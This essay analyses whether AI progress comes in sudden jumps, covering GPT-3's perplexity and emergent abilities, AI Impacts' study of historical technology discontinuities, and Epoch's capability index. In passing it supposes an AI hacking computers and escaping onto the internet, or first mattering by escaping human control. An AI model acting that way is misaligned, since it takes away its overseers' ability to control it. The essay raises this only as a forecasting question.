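They mostly argued about perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts real text. Researchers calculate it by taking the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the words that actually came next, then dividing one by that mean. If a model gives the right word a probability of 1/2 the first time and 1/8 the second, the geometric mean is 1/4 (the square root of 1/16) and the perplexity is 4. This is equivalent, on average, to choosing between four equally likely words, so a lower score is better.

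*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3 and reported a perplexity of 20.5 on the Penn Treebank, a collection of text that predates the modern internet. The previous record for a model with no special training on that collection was GPT-2's 35.8. GPT-3 therefore typically assigned the right word a probability of about 4.9%, up from about 2.8% for GPT-2.

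One commenter had kept a graph of the best Penn Treebank scores over the years. GPT-3 was ahead of the trend, but the commenter thought ordinary progress would have reached the same score in another year or two.

We would expect a lead of about that size from the budget alone. Shah and colleagues cite an estimate that compute in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year. At that rate, a hundredfold increase would take 3.3 years. Christiano thought spending rose about a hundredfold between GPT-2 and GPT-3, which came out 15 months apart. If GPT-2 was on trend, GPT-3 was about two years early.

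The jump nearly disappears if we plot the error against compute instead of time. Brown and colleagues trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on the same amount of text. The models' errors followed the earlier scaling law over a further hundredfold increase in compute, with only a slight departure.

Forecasters had also done reasonably well at predicting the things they measured. On Metaculus, a forecasting website, they expected a better Penn Treebank score in 2019 than anyone achieved, though this was mostly because the question was badly worded. In early 2020 they expected models to get much larger. Christiano said that GPT-3 was much closer to what he expected than to what Yudkowsky expected.

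### The missing threshold

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, thought perplexity was "a precise answer to the wrong question". He believed strongly in scaling, and his essay *Scaling Hypothesis* complains about how unpopular the idea was, but he said GPT-3's impact had nothing to do with its Penn Treebank score. He imagined asking someone who forecasts from a graph of these scores what score a model would need to hack computers and escape onto the internet, and whether learning from a few examples begins at 100 million parameters or 100 billion. The imagined forecaster can't answer either question and offers to extrapolate the scores instead.

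Another commenter compared predicting these abilities to predicting when Go programs would beat human professionals. If we plot the programs' Elo ratings over time and draw a horizontal line at the professionals' rating, programs will start to win around the time the curve crosses that line. We can therefore predict a sudden change in match results from a smooth curve. People had a similar curve for perplexity, but they didn't know where to draw the lines that would mark new abilities.

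Yudkowsky agreed with Gwern. He cared about a smooth perplexity graph only if it had a known relation to questions like these. He suspected a "shell game", in which abilities jump and somebody points to another measure that stayed smooth, then tells everyone that AGI's abilities will be smooth too.

Christiano replied that people usually extrapolate performance on the tasks they care about, not just perplexity. He offered to predict revenue, jobs or any existing benchmark, and asked Yudkowsky to propose something else if those were the wrong measures. The commenter with the graph also cited a Google paper on chatbots, in which perplexity had an almost linear relationship with people's ratings of how sensible and specific the replies were.

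Brown and colleagues had run a test of this kind, asking about 80 people per model to tell its short news articles from real ones. People were right 76% of the time with the smallest model and 52% with the largest, barely better than guessing. Most of that drop came between the smallest model and the second-smallest, where people were right 61% of the time. The last step, from 13 billion parameters to 175 billion, lowered the figure only from 55% to 52%. Fluent writing was much of what impressed people about GPT-3, but by this measure the full model was only slightly better than the next largest.

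The chatbot ratings suggest that perplexity was a better guide to general quality than Gwern allowed. His objection still holds for particular abilities, which matter most for danger. No model has taken over the world, so we don't know what perplexity score corresponds to that ability.

### Who predicted it

Gwern challenged the others to name anyone who had predicted in 2018 that a model with 1.5 billion parameters would behave like GPT-2, and that another tenfold increase would produce few-shot learning, the ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. The commenter with the graph couldn't, but said that was a much more specific prediction than models reaching GPT-3's measured performance. The commenter also didn't know of anyone in Christiano's camp who had called such abilities unlikely.

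Another participant thought the lack of predictions was evidence of how hard they were to make. Predicting abilities from scale would be a very valuable skill, so if nobody had tried, it was probably too hard. The participant acknowledged that OpenAI had made a prediction of sorts by betting heavily on scale, and that Christiano might deserve some credit because he worked there at the time.

Yudkowsky told Christiano that it wasn't enough to be unsurprised afterwards. He gave Dario Amodei some credit for GPT-2 and GPT-3, saying Amodei had "clearly called it in advance". In a 2023 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*, Amodei explained how he came to expect scaling to work. While working on speech recognition at the Chinese company Baidu, he added layers to recurrent networks, trained them for longer, and saw very consistent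 improvements. By 2017 he had seen the same pattern in robotics and in the video game Dota. GPT-1 then convinced him that a model trained to predict text was "halfway to everywhere".

He wrote this up in a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". In a second interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he dated the document to 2017 but also said that GPT-1 had just come out, which would make it 2018. He recalled that in 2019 he still gave scaling perhaps a 50% chance of leading to very powerful AI.

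Amodei had predicted that scaling would work, but not which abilities would appear at which size. He told Patel that a model's overall error is sometimes predictable to several significant figures, while specific abilities are "very hard to predict". When he worked on GPT-2 and GPT-3, the ability to do arithmetic or write code sometimes appeared very abruptly. He compared predicting abilities to predicting the weather, where averages are predictable but a particular day is not. So even Amodei, the forecaster whom Yudkowsky credited, could not have answered most of Gwern's questions.

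However, GPT-2 did have a weak early version of few-shot learning. Amodei remembered giving it a list of house sizes and prices, which it continued by doing a rough linear regression, though nobody had trained it to do that. He attributed this to the variety of its training text. GPT-1 had trained mostly on fiction, and getting better at fiction had not helped it much with other kinds of writing.

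Brown and colleagues also started from GPT-2's early results. GPT-2 had answered only 4% of the questions in Natural Questions, a standard collection, without training on them. They thought this kind of learning could plausibly improve with scale, as prediction error had, and they trained GPT-3 to test this. GPT-3 answered 14.6% of the questions with no examples in the prompt and 29.9% with several. Few-shot learning therefore surprised most people, but OpenAI had already hypothesized it. Anyone who had experimented with GPT-2 could have seen hints of it, though probably not how useful it would become.

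### Choosing the measure afterwards

GPT-3's results offer evidence both for and against a break in the trend. Brown and colleagues found fairly smooth improvement with model size on most tasks, including trivia questions. But accuracy on three-digit addition rose from less than 10% for the version with 13 billion parameters to 80.2% for the full model with 175 billion. Even the full model could reverse the letters of a word less than 1% of the time.

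The more measures people have, the easier it is to find one that supports their side. Suppose we have 200 independent tests, and each has a 2% chance of showing a jump because of noise or some quirk. Someone who searches them all has a 98% chance of finding at least one jump (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰), and will also find plenty of smooth curves. A single example picked after seeing the results is therefore weak evidence for either side. It would be much stronger if the person had named the test beforehand, as Christiano kept asking Yudkowsky to do.

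The commenter with the graph found it suspicious that the abilities people said had jumped were the ones that were hard to measure. Arithmetic is a good counterexample, because its answers are easy to check. Brown and colleagues also tested whether GPT-3 had memorised the answers. Only 17 of their 2,000 three-digit additions appeared in the training data, and the model made mistakes such as failing to carry a one, which suggests that it was attempting the calculation.

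But OpenAI tested no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, a gap of more than thirteenfold. Addition might have improved gradually across models of intermediate size. A commenter pointed out that every ability looks continuous if we test enough sizes, but that developers increase model size in large steps, and a single step can produce half of an ability's total improvement. A dangerous ability could likewise improve smoothly with size and still make most of its improvement between one model and its successor, leaving no weaker model in which anyone could have noticed it first.

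### Emergent abilities

Researchers began to study these jumps systematically in 2022. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. In practice, they looked for tasks on which models score near chance up to a certain scale and well above chance beyond that scale. They plotted results on eight such tasks for five families of language models and listed many more, with the scale at which each ability first appeared. Some of their examples are below.

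| Ability | Model | Training operations | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 8-digit numbers by writing out the steps, after extra training | LaMDA (Google) | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ | 40 million |
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 2.3 × 10²² | 13 billion |
| Solving maths word problems better by writing out the reasoning | LaMDA | 1.3 × 10²³ | 68 billion |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 175 billion |
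| MMLU, a multiple-choice test on 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 175 billion |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM (Google) | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 540 billion |

An ability can count as emergent long before it is reliable. The table dates three-digit arithmetic to the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3, which got fewer than a tenth of those problems right. A model that has to produce the exact number has almost no chance of guessing it, so even a few correct answers stand out. If the table required reliable answers, it would date the ability at least one model later.

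The last row is directly relevant to whether AI needs new ideas. GPT-3 did no better than chance on this test. Brown and colleagues suggested that GPT-3's design might be the reason, and proposed building a model that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later beat chance with the same basic design as GPT-3 and about eight times the compute. A forecaster in 2020 could reasonably, but wrongly, have listed this ability as one that needed a new idea.

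These thresholds also vary between families of models, so one family's threshold may not hold for the next. Wei and colleagues found 14 tasks on which a version of PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance, although larger versions of GPT-3 and LaMDA, trained with more compute, did not. They thought better training data might be one reason.

They also found no pattern in which tasks jump. Two of them sorted 210 tasks by hand from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests contributed by many researchers. They expected reasoning tasks to jump more often than others, but found no clear trend. Arithmetic and mathematics had a relatively low share of sudden improvements, even though some of the earliest examples were in arithmetic.

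### Whether the scoring rule creates the jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from how researchers score models' answers. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their central claim that "nonlinear or discontinuous metrics produce seemingly emergent abilities", and that linear or continuous metrics produce smooth and predictable changes.

Suppose a model scores a point only if it gets every token of an answer right. If it gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets an answer of L tokens right with probability p^L. Suppose also that p rises steadily across a series of models.

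| Chance of getting one token right | Chance of getting 5 tokens right | Chance of getting 10 tokens right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 17% | 3% |
| 80% | 33% | 11% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% |

Grading each token separately shows steady progress, but grading whole ten-token answers shows almost none for the first three models and then a rapid rise. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) points out that such a curve looks even more abrupt when it is plotted from only a few widely spaced models.

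We can try this on GPT-3's arithmetic by treating a three-digit addition as three separate digits, which is only roughly how the model writes numbers. Getting 80.2% of these sums right then requires about 93% accuracy per digit, because 0.93³ ≈ 0.80. The 13-billion-parameter model got under 10% of them right, which implies at most 46% accuracy per digit. So scoring only whole answers turns a doubling of per-digit accuracy into a more than eightfold increase in the score.

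But at 93% per digit, the formula gives GPT-3 a score of about 69% on five-digit sums, and it got only 9 to 10%. Its accuracy per digit must have fallen as the numbers got longer, to about 62%. Longer sums were harder because each digit was harder to get right, as well as because there were more digits.

Schaeffer and colleagues replotted published results using continuous measures and mostly found smooth curves, though according to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), they accepted that some real discontinuities could exist. Amodei also described gradual improvement in his 2023 interview. A model's chance of producing the right sum might rise suddenly, but the probability it gives to that sum will have climbed from one in a million to one in a thousand long before.

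Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the models' prediction error on the correct answers fell even while their scores were no better than chance. But they thought the explanation was incomplete, because some abilities still appeared suddenly when answers got partial credit, and others appeared suddenly on multiple-choice tests, where the length of the answer can't be the cause.

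There is also the practical objection that, for many uses, marking the whole answer is the right way to measure what a model can do. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a program with one wrong line may not run, so the jump is real for anyone who depends on the model. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, discusses whether an ability that looks smooth on a finer measure should still count as emergent. It should if the question is how abruptly a model becomes useful or dangerous. But Schaeffer and colleagues have a good reply on whether anyone could have seen the jump coming, because researchers could have tracked the finer measure beforehand.

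But they could have done so only if they had thought of the task and knew the right answer. That is easy for addition but much harder for an ability nobody has thought to test.

### Forecasting abilities from prediction error

Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested the scoring-rule explanation on MMLU and on C-Eval, a Chinese exam. They took models saved at intermediate points in training and measured their accuracy, along with two continuous scores: the probability the model gave to the correct choice, and the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the model's probabilities and the truth. Performance on all three measures began to improve only once the model's prediction error on its training text had fallen below a certain level.

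This is good evidence that the scoring rule doesn't create every threshold. It also supplies one of the horizontal lines that Gwern said were missing, since it links an ability to a level of prediction error, which people can forecast. But researchers found that level only after models had crossed it. They can use it to predict when the next model will pass the same exam, but not to find the threshold for an ability that no model has shown.

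Later work has not removed this limit. The 2025 study of phase transitions found some abrupt changes inside small models even though it used continuous measures instead of test scores. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. In the studies that Shah and colleagues cite, researchers could forecast average scores across many tasks from much smaller models but had more trouble with individual tasks, which is close to what Amodei said about the weather.

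### The MATH and MMLU forecasts

A fairer test of forecasters is to choose the measures before the results are known. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasting contests on AI benchmarks. One benchmark was MATH, a collection of competition math problems on which the best model then scored about 7%. Forecasters expected the best score to be about 13% by the middle of 2022, and it was about 50%. On MMLU they expected 57%, and the best score was about 68%.

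The measures were chosen in advance, so hindsight in choosing them can't explain these misses. But the misses aren't clear breaks in a trend either, because MATH had come out only that year and had almost no history to extrapolate from. The winning system also combined several methods rather than relying on a single new invention. Google trained PaLM further on mathematical text, had it write out its working, and used the most common answer from many attempts. Each of these steps helped, and forecasters apparently didn't expect anyone to combine them so soon. The forecasters also overestimated progress in making image recognition resistant to deliberate tampering.

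### In what sense GPT-3 was a jump

GPT-3 was clearly a jump in the sense that it surprised people. Few people expected a language model to learn tasks from its prompt so well, and those who did couldn't predict which abilities would come next.

OpenAI changed little in GPT-2's design to make GPT-3, except for some of the attention layers, so GPT-3 was not a jump in the sense of a single new idea.

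Whether GPT-3 broke a measured trend depends on the measure. Its perplexity was one or two years ahead of the trend, a small jump that OpenAI's spending can explain. Three-digit addition improved enormously in one step, but nobody had been tracking it in language models, so there was no earlier trend to break. Christiano predicted a similar exchange about AlphaGo Zero, in which one side points to an ability that appeared without warning and the other points to a trend that nobody had plotted beforehand.

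GPT-3 is therefore poor evidence that AI will see more inventions as big as the transformer, though it is better evidence that people can be badly surprised without one. Surprises from scaling come when somebody finishes training a much larger model, so developers can know when to look for new abilities even if they don't know which ones to expect.

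## How often technologies jump

The transformer and GPT-3 are only two cases, and people disagree about both. Between 2015 and 2020, AI Impacts searched for jumps in the histories of 38 measures of technology, in fields including bridges, explosives and cotton gins. DeepMind's safety plan cites this research as a reason to expect few jumps in AI.

### How AI Impacts looked for jumps

The researchers began by asking for examples on Facebook and Quora, searching Google Images for abrupt graphs, and offering bounties of $50 to $500, as Discover reported. They collected about ninety suggestions. When AI Impacts described its method in December 2019, they still had about fifty to examine or finish.

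For each technology, the researchers needed a measure of progress with a historical record. For cotton gins, this could be the weight of cotton that one worker cleans in a day, or the cost of cleaning it. They avoided measures that nobody cares about, such as the number of live fish in Times Square, because it is easy to invent a measure that jumps.

They then worked out how fast the measure had been improving before each new record. If the last record was 600 units, set five years ago, and the earlier rate was two units a year, a new record of 800 is 100 years of progress at that rate. It took five years, so it counts as a jump of 95 years. Because they subtracted the waiting time, a field that makes no progress for a century and then returns to its earlier trend all at once doesn't count as having jumped.

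A jump counted as large if it was worth at least 100 years of progress at the previous rate. A researcher also judged whether the earlier data formed a clear trend that the new record plainly broke, and called the jump "robust" if so. Without this check, sparse or noisy data would produce many jumps that mean little.

AI Impacts found 63 events that put some measure at least ten years ahead of its trend. Ten of them produced jumps that were both large and robust, and the other 53 produced smaller or less robust ones. These are the ten:

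| Event | Year | Measure | Approximate jump in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | 2650 BC | Tallest structure | 8,500 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Largest ship | 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,100 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable | 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,300 |
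| Paris Gun, a German cannon | 1918 | Greatest altitude | 230 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of travel across the Atlantic | 350 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | 130 |
| First nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power by weight | 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | 500 |
| YBCO, a ceramic superconductor | 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

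The last row shows how the calculation works. A superconductor carries electricity with no resistance, but only below a certain temperature, and researchers want that temperature to be as high as possible. The first known superconductor, discovered in 1911, was mercury, which works up to about 4 kelvin (4 degrees above absolute zero). By 1986 the record was 35 kelvin, a rise of about 31 kelvin in 75 years, or 0.41 a year. In 1987 a material called YBCO reached 93 kelvin. The extra 58 kelvin would have taken about 141 years at the old rate but took only one, so AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* gives a jump of 140 years.

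The record then rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, about 14 times the earlier rate. Fifteen of the 38 trends sharply changed speed at some point, and in 14 of those at least one of the changes coincided with a jump. The airspeed record, for instance, rose by 16 miles an hour each year until a British jet, the Fairey Delta 2, jumped ahead in 1956, and by 129 a year afterwards. The researchers noticed this pattern quickly and said somebody should check it. If it holds, a jump often starts a period of faster progress, and forecasts based on the old trend will keep being too low.

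Some jumps happened even though the technology improved steadily. The Wright Flyer of 1903 was already about as fast as the best ocean liners, but it couldn't fly anywhere near the roughly 1,600 miles needed to cross the Atlantic. Aircraft gained speed and range for 16 years without affecting the record for the fastest crossing. Then one could fly far enough, and it crossed about four times as fast as the best ship. AI could produce a jump in the same way if it needs several abilities before it can do a job. But somebody tracking the speed and range of aircraft could have predicted the jump in crossing speed.

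### Measures that start from zero

The ten events don't include anything that started from zero, like the first scooter. AI Impacts considers separately whether AGI might start at a high level on some measure that had always been zero. The first aeroplane, for example, was 40 feet wide, and its builders didn't have to start with a tiny one.

AI Impacts answers that any new ability that matters should also improve some older, broader measure, such as the profit people can make from given resources. For example, nobody had sent a telegram across the Atlantic before the first transatlantic telegraph cable, but ships had carried messages across it for centuries, so the cable still counts as a jump in message speed. This answer is less convincing for an AI that first matters by escaping human control, since nobody has a record of smaller successes to compare it with.

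### Sempere's count

AI Impacts mostly studied technologies that someone suspected had jumped, so its figures can't show how common jumps are in general. AI Impacts says the figures are at most a loose upper bound.

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, tried to get a fairer sample by taking 50 technologies from Wikipedia's history of technology, whose editors probably weren't thinking about jumps. He read about each one and judged whether its progress had been discontinuous. He thought 19 had jumped, 13 might have, and 18 probably hadn't. He called 12 of the jumps big.

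Sempere's standard was looser than AI Impacts's, which found large and robust jumps in 12 of its 38 trends, or 32%. He assumed about a third of his big jumps would pass the stricter test, which gives four technologies in 50, or 8%.

A researcher who had worked on the AI Impacts study replied that this might be too high. Sempere's entries ranged from condoms to the whole of robotics, and most of the broad categories might contain a jump somewhere even if jumps are very rare for any single technology. Sempere sorted his entries into broad and narrow ones and found big jumps in 24% of each group. That suggests breadth had not inflated his count, although 50 entries are too few to be sure. He also admitted that his interest in jumps may have led him to see too many.

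The figure may also be too low. AI Impacts had studied seven of the technologies that Sempere rated as plausibly having big jumps, and found large and robust jumps in three of them, which is more than a third. Sempere also thought that the robustness test excluded real jumps, such as the fall in book prices after the printing press, because good data was lacking. The researcher thought it plausible that AI is itself one of the broad categories, because the jumps people worry about would change the whole field rather than one part of it.

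### Chess, image recognition and Go

AI Impacts found no jump of ten years or more in the two AI trends it studied. The rating of the best chess program stayed close to its trend from 1984 to 2018, apart from the jump of about five years in 2007. Yudkowsky had guessed, without much confidence, that the graph would rise faster around Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion in 1997, and again around DeepMind's programs. Christiano pointed him to the same list of ratings, but warned that its latest entry probably came from an early neural-network program, so it might not show the full effect of the new method.

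AlexNet, which won the ImageNet contest in 2012, was only a few years ahead of the contest's trend. But the contest started in 2010, so that trend is based on two earlier years of results, which is too few to say with much confidence whether AlexNet broke it.

AI Impacts has not studied AlphaGo or its successors, so the best available analysis is Christiano's. He said that Go programs had gained about one stone a year since 1980 and had reached a strong amateur level by 2012. By DeepMind's figures, the first version of AlphaGo was four or five stones stronger about four years later, including one stone from extra hardware, which is almost exactly on trend. The self-taught version that followed gained about eight more stones, which is why Christiano eventually put it ten years ahead of the trend.

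Yudkowsky thought that going from good amateur to top professional was an enormous improvement for programs to make in four years, and he doubted that the programs of 2012 had been as strong as a good amateur. He also didn't remember anyone in the field saying a year beforehand that programs were about to beat professionals. He said it would have been impressive if Christiano had predicted it at the time.

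We can't tell from comparing 2012 with 2016 whether the older Go programs kept improving in between or stalled until DeepMind replaced them. AI Impacts would find no jump in either case, because it subtracts the waiting time. But if the older programs were still improving, they might have reached the same level without a new idea. If they had stalled, the trend continued only because somebody found one, and the people who knew the older programs best would have been the most surprised. A stall would fit Yudkowsky's view that techniques saturate. It would also fit Christiano's view that long trends are the best guide, since a forecaster who extended the trend despite the stall would have been right.

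### How much the measure matters

Even nuclear weapons, the most famous of the ten jumps, didn't jump on every measure. Explosives had become about four times as powerful by weight in over a thousand years, and then the bombs of 1945 were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. But AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* found no clear improvement in cost, though the evidence on prices is thin. A bomb of the kind dropped on Nagasaki cost about $335 million in 2014 dollars and released as much energy as 20,000 tons of TNT. That is almost $17,000 per ton of TNT equivalent, while TNT itself cost about $10,000 a ton.

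The first telegraph cable is similar. It took 16 hours to send a 98-word message, so a ship was faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words. People had the same kind of argument about GPT-3, which jumped on some measures and hardly at all on others.

The size of a jump also depends on the shape of the earlier trend. The *Great Eastern* was 400 years early if ship sizes were growing exponentially. But they seem to have been growing faster than that, and on the steeper curve the ship was only 11 or 13 years early.

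The nuclear jump also has little to do with Yudkowsky's comparison of AI to nuclear weapons. Katja Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, points out that his analogy concerns how a single nuclear pile goes very quickly from almost inert to extremely reactive as people add material, not how powerful a bomb is compared with TNT. The 7,000-year jump therefore doesn't add support for his analogy.

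One LessWrong commenter thought the exercise was almost useless, because with enough hindsight and measures to choose from, any development can be made to look continuous. They suggested asking instead whether a change was sudden for the people who had to respond to it. European ships, for example, would have seemed sudden to the Aztecs even if they had improved gradually. Sempere answered that if he had explained away some jumps like this, the true number would be higher than his count. That is a fair defence of the count as a lower bound, but it doesn't address whether the people affected would have had any warning.

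### Jumps that people paid for

A burst of spending can produce a jump without much of a new idea. The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel made the *Great Eastern* about five times as heavy as any earlier ship, and it lost money for years. The Germans seem to have wanted the Paris Gun mainly to frighten Parisians, and could perhaps have built one earlier if they had seen a use for it. The US government spent about $26 billion, in 2014 dollars, to develop nuclear weapons, though that jump also involved a new idea.

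Another commenter on Sempere's post calculated what such a burst could do in AI. A secret government project that had been running for five years might cost $1 trillion, compared with about $100 million for the largest AI projects of the time. Training budgets were already growing so fast that this 10,000-fold increase would put the project just under four years ahead, which AI Impacts wouldn't count as a jump even though it would shock everyone.

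Measuring jumps in years generally makes them look larger in slow fields. Before the Pyramid of Djoser, the tallest structures had taken thousands of years to grow from 5 metres to 13, so a 62-metre pyramid was bound to look thousands of years early. AI improves about 11-fold a year, so a new idea would need to have the same effect as multiplying compute by about 26 billion to put the field just ten years ahead (11¹⁰ ≈ 2.6 × 10¹⁰).

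### Whether bridges and ships are the right comparison

Yudkowsky and Bensinger would object to the sample even if AI Impacts had chosen it at random, because they deny that bridges and ships are evidence about minds. Yudkowsky said that he expected AGI to be different, and that if it were like coal or nuclear weapons, he would not be much more worried about it than about them. Christiano expected AGI to resemble computers, aeroplanes, cars, solar panels and "basically anything else". He considered nuclear weapons the most extreme plausible case, and noted that even they took years of work by a country responsible for about 35% of the world's spending on munitions.

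Cotra replies that the sample shows how often hard work produces a big improvement. This is sensible, but people weren't working hard to improve many of the things AI Impacts measured. For example, few people before 1918 were trying to send objects as high as possible.

AI Impacts also sorted its measures in a way that helps test her argument. Sixteen measured features that are desirable but not a product's main purpose, like the size of a ship, and had 32 large jumps in total, counting those that weren't robust. Six measured how well a product did its main job, like the amount of cotton a worker could clean in a day, and had no large jumps. Christiano and Cotra would expect this, because people try harder to improve a product's main function.

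But six trends is a small sample. Since 23 of the 38 trends had no large jump, six chosen at random would all lack one about 5% of the time ((23/38)⁶ ≈ 0.05). Comparing several categories also gives a fair chance of finding one difference this large by luck. The researchers did not test the effect of effort directly, and listed it as a question for later work.

### A fair starting probability

Before finishing its investigation, AI Impacts had verified about five jumps of more than ten years and called the base rate for large jumps "extremely low". The finished study lists 15 events with robust jumps of at least ten years, and AI Impacts concluded that jumps were more common than it had thought, though still not very common.

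On average, a trend had a large and robust jump in about 0.1% of years, which gives any one trend a 2% chance over 20 years. Sempere arrived at the same yearly rate for technologies in general. For AI, he guessed a 30% chance that the field ever has such a jump, and a 2% chance each year if it is the kind of field that does. Together, these give AI about a 10% chance of a jump over 20 years. He said he had not derived these numbers in a principled way and might change them substantially after more thought.

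The chance that a jump carries AI to AGI depends on the share of progress that comes in jumps. Large and robust jumps were rare, but they accounted for 14% of progress in the average trend, so the chance is 14% if the threshold for AGI lies at a random point. This is probably too high, because AI Impacts was looking for trends with jumps. In the trends with at least one large and robust jump, such jumps accounted for 38% of progress. If only 8% of technologies have one, as Sempere estimated, the average share falls to about 3%.

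If AI is comparable to other technologies, 3% to 14% is a reasonable starting estimate of the probability that it reaches AGI through a jump worth a century of earlier progress. The lower end seems more plausible because AI already progresses so fast. If Bensinger is right, these numbers deserve little weight, and evidence about how intelligence works is a better guide.

The chance that at least one measure of AI jumps is higher than the chance that a particular one does. A commenter on Sempere's post pointed out that a jump in any strategically important ability would matter, such as reasoning or writing code. If there were 20 such abilities, each with an independent 0.1% chance of jumping each year, at least one would jump in about 2% of years.

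AI Impacts reported only jumps of at least ten years, so these figures don't show how often a field jumps ahead by just a year or two, as in GPT-3's lead in perplexity or the transformer's lead by Epoch's estimate.

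## Whether progress since GPT-3 has come in jumps

We need a measure that covers several years to look for jumps since GPT-3, but most tests of AI don't stay useful that long. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models get nearly everything right and the test no longer shows which is better.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

In 2025 Epoch AI launched the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combined nearly 40 benchmarks into one scale. The index now has more than 50, according to Globaia, a website that charts trends in AI. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic research on AI, uses the index to measure how outdated the models in published studies are. It groups the benchmarks into coding, mathematics, knowledge, writing and "agentic" tasks, in which a model takes a series of actions by itself.

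The method comes from educational testing. Each model gets one number for its ability, and each benchmark gets one for its difficulty. A model's expected score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the two. In the simplest version, the expected score is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)), so a model whose ability equals the difficulty is expected to score 50%, a model one unit above it 73%, and a model two units above it 88%.

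Models can be compared without all having taken the same tests. Suppose an old model took an easy test and a medium one, and a new model took the medium test and a hard one. The medium test shows how far apart the models are, and the new model's results then show how much harder the hard test is. A computer finds the model abilities and test difficulties that best fit all the known scores. The calculation doesn't use release dates, yet *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, still finds a roughly straight rise over time. The paper also tests ways to detect a sudden acceleration.

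The scale has no natural unit, so Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places every other model relative to those two. Epoch recalculates the whole index when it adds new results, so old scores change. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in one edition, 126.2 in the September 2026 edition and, according to Globaia, 122 in November.

### The step of September 2024

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models. A reasoning model learns to predict text, as earlier models did, but it also learns by reinforcement. It attempts a problem many times, writing out its working, and a program checks the final answers. Training then makes the working that led to correct answers more likely. When asked a question, the model may write pages of working before a one-line answer, so each reply takes much more compute.

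In Epoch AI's data, the best score rose from 126.2 (GPT-4) in March 2023 to 130.0 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) in June 2024, or about 3 points a year. Less than three months later, o1-mini scored 136.6. At the earlier rate, that 6.6-point gain would have taken about 2.2 years, so o1-mini arrived about two years ahead of that trend.

But this rate depends on only two scores, and Epoch's 90% interval for GPT-4 is 121 to 130. Epoch fits a line through all the record-setting non-reasoning models, up to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and gets about 6 points a year. At that rate, o1-mini arrived a little under a year early. If we use November's lower score for GPT-4, the two-score calculation also gives about 6 points a year, so Epoch's recalculation alone halves the jump.

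Models without reasoning were also improving. Twelve days after o1-mini came out, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 132.7, and GPT-4.5 passed o1-mini five months later.

The Chinese company DeepSeek provides a cleaner comparison, because it made its reasoning model R1 from an ordinary model, V3, that it had released a month earlier. V3 scored 133.1 and R1 scored 139.7, so reasoning again added 6.6 points, or roughly a year of progress at the old rate. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took only about 18% more compute than training V3, though R1 also costs more to run.

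None of these figures is close to ten years. At 6 points a year, o1-mini would have needed a score above 190 to be ten years ahead of schedule, and no model has come close to that. Even at 3 points a year, it would have needed about 161, which no model reached until GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. Including the next step gives a similar result. OpenAI's full o1 scored 142.7 in December 2024, so the record rose 12.7 points in six months. That is about two years of progress at Epoch's rate, or a year and a half ahead of schedule.

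The index provides little evidence about the years just after GPT-3, because too few models from those years have scores on the same tests. In an edition that Epoch extended back to December 2021, the largest step was GPT-3.5, which beat the previous record by 8.7 points in March 2022. But its uncertainty interval overlaps almost completely with that of the previous record holder.

### A change of level and a change of slope

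A new method can improve every later model by a fixed amount without changing the rate of progress. AI Impacts measured this kind of change, a change of level. A new method can also make progress faster from then on, which is a change of slope. A change of slope may be barely visible at first, but its effect grows every year.

Reasoning models seem to have brought both a jump and faster growth afterward. Epoch fits separate lines to the record-setting models with and without reasoning. In September 2024 the reasoning line was 4.7 points higher, and it then rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the non-reasoning line. By September 2026 it was about 20 points above where the older line would have been, which is more than three years of progress at the old rate. The initial jump accounts for only about a quarter of that lead, and the faster growth accounts for the rest.

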